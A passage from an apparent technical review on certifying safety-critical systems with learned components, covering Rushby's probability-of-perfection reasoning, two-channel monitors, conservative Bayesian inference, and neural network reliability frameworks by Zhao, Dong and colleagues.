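| ISO/IEC 24029 | First two parts available | One type of robustness assessment | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Left to the manufacturer | No universal figure |
| AMLAS | Published in 2021 | Accepted as verification evidence, at the developer's choice | Depends on the safety requirements |

Levy and Perl consider the lack of a required number a serious gap in AI regulation generally, and their proposed certificate would fill it.

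### Does official acceptance mean fewer accidents?

Aviation software has an excellent record of implementing its requirements. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that since DO-178B appeared in 1992, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to do so. But this doesn't count deaths caused by the wrong requirements. In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software working as designed responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

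The record also can't show which parts of the standard prevent accidents, because developers carry out reviews, tests and coverage measurements on the same software, and aircraft have backup systems and trained pilots. Proofs have replaced only some of the tests on some aircraft, so the overall record provides very little evidence about whether proofs work better than tests. There is no comparable record for learned components, and the rules mostly reflect the judgement of committees that include the manufacturers who will have to follow them.

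Official acceptance is therefore good evidence that informed people found a method reasonable, but weak evidence that it reduces accidents. Airbus may be able to provide better evidence, because its aircraft have flown for millions of hours with some functions that engineers verified by proof and others that they verified by unit testing. If the two groups of functions were similarly difficult, the number of faults that later appeared in each would show directly how the methods compare.

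## How can proof and test results be weighed together in one safety argument?

Certification rules sometimes let engineers replace a test with a proof, but they don't give assessors a way to combine the two. Combining them is awkward because a test campaign produces a failure rate, while a proof produces no number. In 2000, Bev Littlewood suggested getting around this by asking how likely the software is to be perfect. Rushby then worked out what the idea means for formal verification.

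### From doubt about a proof to a failure rate

Software is perfect, in Littlewood's sense, if it will never fail however long people use it. Perfection is a stronger claim than correctness, because a program can meet its requirements and still fail if the requirements are wrong. Few assessors would say they are certain a program is perfect, but they may be willing to give a probability that it is. One way to interpret that probability is as the share of programs that would never fail, among all those that comparable teams might have written for the same job with the same checks.

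Now take one random demand. The program is either perfect or imperfect, so

P(failure) = P(failure | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(failure | imperfect) × P(imperfect).

A perfect program never fails, so the first product is zero, which leaves

P(failure) = P(failure | imperfect) × P(imperfect).

The assessor may have no idea how often the program would fail if it were imperfect. The most cautious assumption is that it would fail every time, which gives

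P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect).

An assessor who sees a one in 10,000 chance that a verified program is imperfect can therefore claim a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴ per demand before any testing. Tests can lower this figure by putting an upper limit on how often the program would fail if it were imperfect. If they support a limit of 10⁻³ per demand, multiplying the two probabilities gives 10⁻⁷, provided the assessor's beliefs about them are independent.

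Assessors usually have limited confidence in such figures. In his slides on verification and validation, *What Does V&V Actually Achieve?*, Rushby cites a result by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo for this case. The assessor multiplies the bounds on the two factors and adds the doubts about them, so someone who is 95% confident that each factor is below 10⁻³ can be 90% confident that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁶.

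### Where the doubt comes from

Rushby lists three hazards that could make a proof misleading:

- the requirements are wrong;
- engineers have translated the requirements into logic wrongly, or the formal analysis leaves something out;
- the verification tool is unsound.

He thinks wrong requirements cause most failures of safety-critical systems, but he leaves them out of the calculation. He expects assessors to apply the method to small programs that monitor or back up a larger system and take their requirements directly from the safety case. If those requirements are wrong, the approval of the whole system is in doubt, with or without a proof. Of the remaining hazards, he ranks wrong formal statements first, gaps in the analysis second, and unsound tools much lower.

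Rushby then suggests how much doubt an assessor might assign to each.

| Hazard | Suggested doubt | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formal statements | about 10⁻⁴ | Trying to prove things that should follow, and checking that false statements produce counterexamples |
| Gaps in the formal analysis | about 10⁻⁴ | Testing the finished program, and other scrutiny |
| Unsound tool | 10⁻⁵ or less | A small trusted core, a verified checker, or several different checkers |

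These figures add up to about twice Rushby's overall target of 10⁻⁴, which hardly matters when they are this rough. It matters more that they are one expert's judgement, since he bases the ranking on personal experience and offers no data for the numbers. A doubt of 10⁻⁴ about a specification means expecting one bad specification in 10,000 prepared with the same care, and nobody has records of that many to check the figure against.

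Some of these judgements look too generous for neural networks. Rushby knew of no false theorem from a major verification system that had reached wider use, but several network verifiers have given false proofs. Under the 3/n rule, a verifier that made no errors on 3,000 problems with known answers would support a claimed error rate of only 10⁻³, and supporting 10⁻⁵ would take 300,000 problems. Checking each proof with a separate program would be a better justification.

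The chance that the requirements are wrong also needs to go back into the sum. Researchers choose properties such as local robustness because they can state them, not because a safety case calls for them, so this chance may well be larger than all of Rushby's figures combined.

### Multiplying across two channels

The method is most useful for systems with two channels, in which one does the work and a simpler one steps in when something looks unsafe. Engineers can't just multiply the two failure rates, any more than they can for several versions of one program. But they can multiply the main channel's failure rate by the probability that the backup is imperfect. If the backup is perfect, it catches every failure of the main channel. If it is imperfect, the assessor assumes that it misses them all. Since the backup's perfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next,

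P(both fail) ≤ P(main channel fails) × P(backup is imperfect).

If the main channel's failure rate and the figure for the backup are each 10⁻⁴, multiplying them shows that the system fails on at most 10⁻⁸ of demands. Engineers can establish the first figure by testing and use a proof to support the second. Showing 10⁻⁸ by testing alone would take about 300 million failure-free tests.

The result is sensitive to anything that could defeat both channels, so Rushby has the assessor set aside some probability for factors common to both. If the assessor thinks there is a 10⁻⁵ chance that one misunderstanding has defeated both channels, the system's failure probability is about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times higher than the multiplication gives.

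A backup can fail to act when needed, but it can also step in when it shouldn't, and Rushby's slides give a real example of each. During a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in 2005, a monitor failed to respond. On an Airbus A300 in 1997, the cockpit displays rebooted while the crew were recovering from a spin. An unnecessary shutdown may only cost money in a power station, but a car that brakes for no reason on a motorway can cause a crash. Unneeded activations can happen at any time, not just when the main channel fails, so the multiplication doesn't reduce their rate. Rushby notes that the rate for some may need to be as low as 10⁻⁹, and leaves open whether anyone could credibly claim that for a single channel.

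### Can a learned model be perfect?

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues accept the idea of perfection for conventional software but reject it for machine learning, where they argue that "the failures are too easy to find". They doubt that any real-world task has a perfect model, or even a possibly perfect one. They recommend statistical guarantees instead, and would use formal verification only after searches have stopped finding errors.

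The objection is convincing when applied to a network's whole task. The best image classifier that Kaulen trained for the 2026 competition got 14.6% of ordinary test images wrong, so its probability of perfection is zero. The upper bound on its failure probability is then 1, which is true of any system.

An assessor could reply by claiming perfection for only one property on one set of inputs. *Reluplex* proved that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. An assessor can believe that these networks will never break this rule without believing that they are good at avoiding collisions. A 10⁻³ probability that such a claim is wrong seems reasonable if a second program has checked the proof and the deployed system uses the arithmetic that the proof assumed. However, the resulting failure rate counts only violations of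 that rule. Bak and Tran found collisions caused by networks for the same system, which a tiny failure rate for one rule would not have revealed.

Another reply is to verify a simple monitor instead of claiming that the network is perfect. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) mentions a design in which a simpler, verified classifier takes over whenever the main one has low confidence. This works only if the main classifier's confidence drops when it is wrong. Similarly, a monitor that checks a car's planned path against a list of obstacles can't help if the network that made the list missed a pedestrian.

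A monitor with its own radar and a rule such as "brake if anything solid is within stopping distance" avoids both problems, although it may brake unnecessarily for something like a drinks can. The reply therefore works well when a simple measurement, such as speed, altitude or distance, can reveal the danger, but badly when engineers needed the network to recognise the danger.

### An example with a partly proved network

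The same reasoning can combine proof and testing for a single network. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a verifier has proved that a control network never gives a dangerous command in a region containing 99% of the demands it will meet. The assessor sees a 10⁻³ chance that the proof is void, whether because of a bug in the verifier, a wrong specification or a mismatch with the deployed program. Tests support a failure rate of 10⁻³ inside the region if the proof is void, and 10⁻³ outside it. Then:

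- inside the region, 0.99 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.1 × 10⁻⁵;
- outside the region, 0.01 × 10⁻³ = 1.0 × 10⁻⁵.

The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, and 91% of it comes from the 1% of demands that the proof doesn't cover.

Combining proof with testing requires far fewer tests than testing alone. About 3,000 failure-free tests inside the region and 3,000 outside would support each of the two test figures at 95% confidence. The two 5% doubts add up to 10%, so the total holds with 90% confidence, taking the assessor's other two figures as given. Tests alone would need about 210,000 passes to support the same total at the same confidence. But the tester must be able to choose demands from outside the region, because sampling from the whole operational profile would take about 300,000 draws to get 3,000 from outside.

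The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the last row, which removes all the tests and assumes the network always fails wherever no valid proof protects it.

| Change | Failure probability per demand |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The proof covers 99.9% of demands | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tests outside the region support 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The chance that the proof is void falls to 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
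| The chance that the proof is void rises to 10⁻¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The proof covers only 90% of demands | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| There are no tests | 1.1 × 10⁻² |

Extending the proof to nine-tenths of the uncovered demands helps as much as running ten times as many tests outside the region. Double-checking the proof hardly helps, because most of the risk comes from demands it doesn't cover. But if the proof covers every demand, the total risk is 10⁻⁶, all of it from the chance that the proof is void. Engineers would then do best to check the specification and the tool or to run more tests inside the region.

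When tests support the same failure rate everywhere, the assessor only has to compare the share of demands that the proof does not cover with the chance that the proof is void. The larger of the two contributes more of the risk.

The 99% is itself a statistical estimate, but it is easy to obtain for a network with a few physical inputs, because a program can check whether each recorded demand lies inside the region without needing labels.

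For image classifiers, the proved regions cover almost no new photographs, so the calculation gives almost the same total as the test result alone. The proofs may still be valuable against attackers, whose behaviour the calculation leaves out.

### Why belief in perfection makes tests count for more

After a program passes 10,000 tests without a failure, an assessor who started with no view about its failure rate can give only even odds that it will pass all of the next 10,000. An assessor who already had good reason to believe the program was perfect can conclude far more from the same tests.

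Suppose a proof has left an assessor 90% sure that a program is perfect, but the assessor has no idea how often the program fails if it isn't. Ordinary Bayesian statistics would require the assessor to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could honestly do. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the partial belief, and finds the worst result across every possible way of filling in the missing probabilities.

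In this case, 10,000 tests would almost certainly have revealed a high failure rate, and a very low one would be unlikely to cause a failure in the next 10,000 demands. The worst case is a failure rate in between, about 7 × 10⁻⁵, and even then the chance of passing the next 10,000 demands is 97.4%. The chance of failing on the next demand is at most 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, compared with about 10⁻⁴ for an assessor who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely.

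The tests do much less to confirm perfection itself. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, calculates the lowest belief in perfection that an assessor could hold after n passes:

θ / (1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ).

Here θ is the initial belief in perfection, and x is the initial belief that the failure rate is above y. If θ is 90% and the assessor sees a 5% chance that the failure rate exceeds 10⁻³, then 10,000 passes raise the belief in perfection to at least 94.7%. Further passes would not raise this guaranteed minimum, because tests can't distinguish a perfect program from one with an extremely low failure rate.

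This limit matters little in practice. Zhao also analyses "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that a whole fleet would probably never have a failure, which is good enough for most purposes.

The numbers depend heavily on the initial 90%, so an assessor who overrates the proof will also overrate the tests that follow. A single genuine failure reduces the belief in perfection to zero, and Rushby thinks any failure in final testing casts doubt on the whole system's assurance. For a claim about one property, only a violation of that property has this effect, so an assessor has to define what counts as a failure before testing begins.

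### When both kinds of evidence share a flaw

Safety engineers call separate lines of evidence the "legs" of an argument, and a second leg helps most when it relies on different assumptions from the first. Suppose proof and testing each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, only 1% of faults escape both. But suppose half of each method's misses come from one wrong requirement, which the engineers proved the network meets and the testers used to judge results. Then slightly more than 5% of faults escape both, about five times as many as when the misses are independent.

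Zhao models the same problem for a proof. If a program and its specification contain the same mistake, the proof succeeds and the mistake stays. Take an assessor who is 90% sure that a program is perfect and has a flawless verifier, and assume that the specification would never reject a perfect program. In Zhao's model, a successful proof raises the belief in perfection to

0.9 / (0.9 + f),

where f is the chance that the program is faulty in a way the specification allows. With f at 1%, the belief rises to 98.9%. With f at 5%, it rises to only 94.7%. At 10%, every possible fault is one that the specification allows, and the proof adds nothing.

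Zhao also describes a 2007 model by Littlewood and David Wright of an argument with two legs. One leg was a proof that the system met its specification, which might be wrong, and the other was a run of failure-free tests judged by an oracle that might be unreliable. In this model, passing more tests sometimes lowered confidence that the failure rate was small.

An example with invented numbers shows how passing tests can lower confidence. An assessor needs a failure rate below 10⁻³. The assessor is 95% sure that the oracle works and that the system's failure rate is 10⁻⁴, but sees a 5% chance that the oracle overlooks every failure and that the true rate is 10⁻². The system then passes 30,000 tests. This clean record had only a 5% chance of occurring if the oracle works but was certain if it doesn't, so the assessor's confidence that the system meets its target should fall from 95% to about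 49%. It would fall much less if the assessor had also thought the system might be perfect, because perfection would explain the clean record too. Testers can guard against this problem by including some known failures and checking that the oracle catches them.

Proofs and tests of neural networks can share flaws in many ways. If the people who label images overlook wheelchair users, a network that misses them too can pass both a robustness proof and a labelled test. Ivanov and colleagues avoided this problem by driving their racing cars in a real hallway, which exposed a mistake in the proofs' sensor model. A few tests that don't rely on the proof's assumptions can be stronger evidence than thousands that do.

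### Two frameworks for neural networks

Zhao and colleagues' 2020 framework uses proofs to set an initial belief about a network, then updates that belief with conservative Bayesian inference as the network passes tests or operates without failures. Their example is a network with one input. A verifier proves that the network's answer stays constant in an interval around each of several points. If the answers at those points are right, the intervals cover 99% of the range, and every input is equally likely, then the failure rate is at most 1%. The assessor then states their confidence in the remaining assumptions, such as that the verifier is sound and that every input in an interval should get the same label.

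This is a sensible way to start, but Zhao and colleagues reported no case study and left open how to choose that confidence, which is the hardest step. The method also has the same problem with images as the calculation for the partly proved network.

They also proposed a weaker form of perfection for networks. A "possibly perfect" network would make only the errors that are unavoidable because even people disagree about the right label. They cite research on training networks to the best possible fit as support, but a perfect fit to the training data doesn't show that a network will do as well on new data. Later, in the 2023 paper, lead author Xingyu Zhao and other researchers doubted that possibly perfect models exist for real tasks.

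Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed a related method and tried it on real data. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how likely each cell is in use, and estimate how often the network fails within it. The failure rate is then the weighted sum

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ,

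where Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the failure rate there. The cells have to be small enough that all the inputs in one deserve the same label. For images there are far too many cells to check, so the method samples cells around known images, with more weight on images that resemble many others in the data.

Although Dong and colleagues describe this as using robustness evidence, they estimated the failure rates in the cells by sampling, not proof. When they tried a formal verifier on four cells, it couldn't verify any of them. Where a proof is available, it could still replace the sampling, and the assessor would count any unproved part of a cell as failing.

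They applied the method to networks trained in the ordinary way and to networks trained on deliberately altered images, a technique called adversarial training.

| Network | Errors on ordinary test images | Estimated failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, ordinary training | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| MNIST digits, adversarial training | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
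| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

The CIFAR-10 results show why robustness can matter. The first network makes fewer errors on ordinary test inputs, but the second looks much more reliable once the inputs include random disturbances. This conclusion depends on how common the disturbances are, and the method assumes that every input in a cell is equally likely.

The MNIST results are harder to believe. The first network misclassifies 2.4% of ordinary test images and even 0.5% of its training images, yet its estimated failure rate is 0.05%. Unless easy digits are far more common in use than in the test set, that estimate is much too low. The method produced a similarly low estimate on an artificial dataset with two inputs, where the test error was 1.8% but the upper limit on the failure rate was 0.49% at 97.5% confidence.

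One possible cause in the artificial example is how the method labels cells that contain no known example. It assumes the network's most common answer in such a cell is correct, so a cell in which the network is always wrong counts as perfectly safe. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and suggest asking people to label more of these cells.

In case studies by Dong and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate of a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six kinds of object. But it also reduced average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 99% to 80% in a real ground vehicle that had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss may make the system less reliable overall. They also assessed CORONET, a tool that uses a decision tree with 11 inputs, rather than a neural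 network, to predict how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. Their method's result agreed with an estimate from 100,000 ordinary random samples.

The CORONET result suggests that the arithmetic works when there are few inputs. The next step for images is to predict a network's failure rate on a new set of labelled photographs and then count its mistakes. A few thousand photographs would be enough to show whether an estimate like 0.05% is roughly right.
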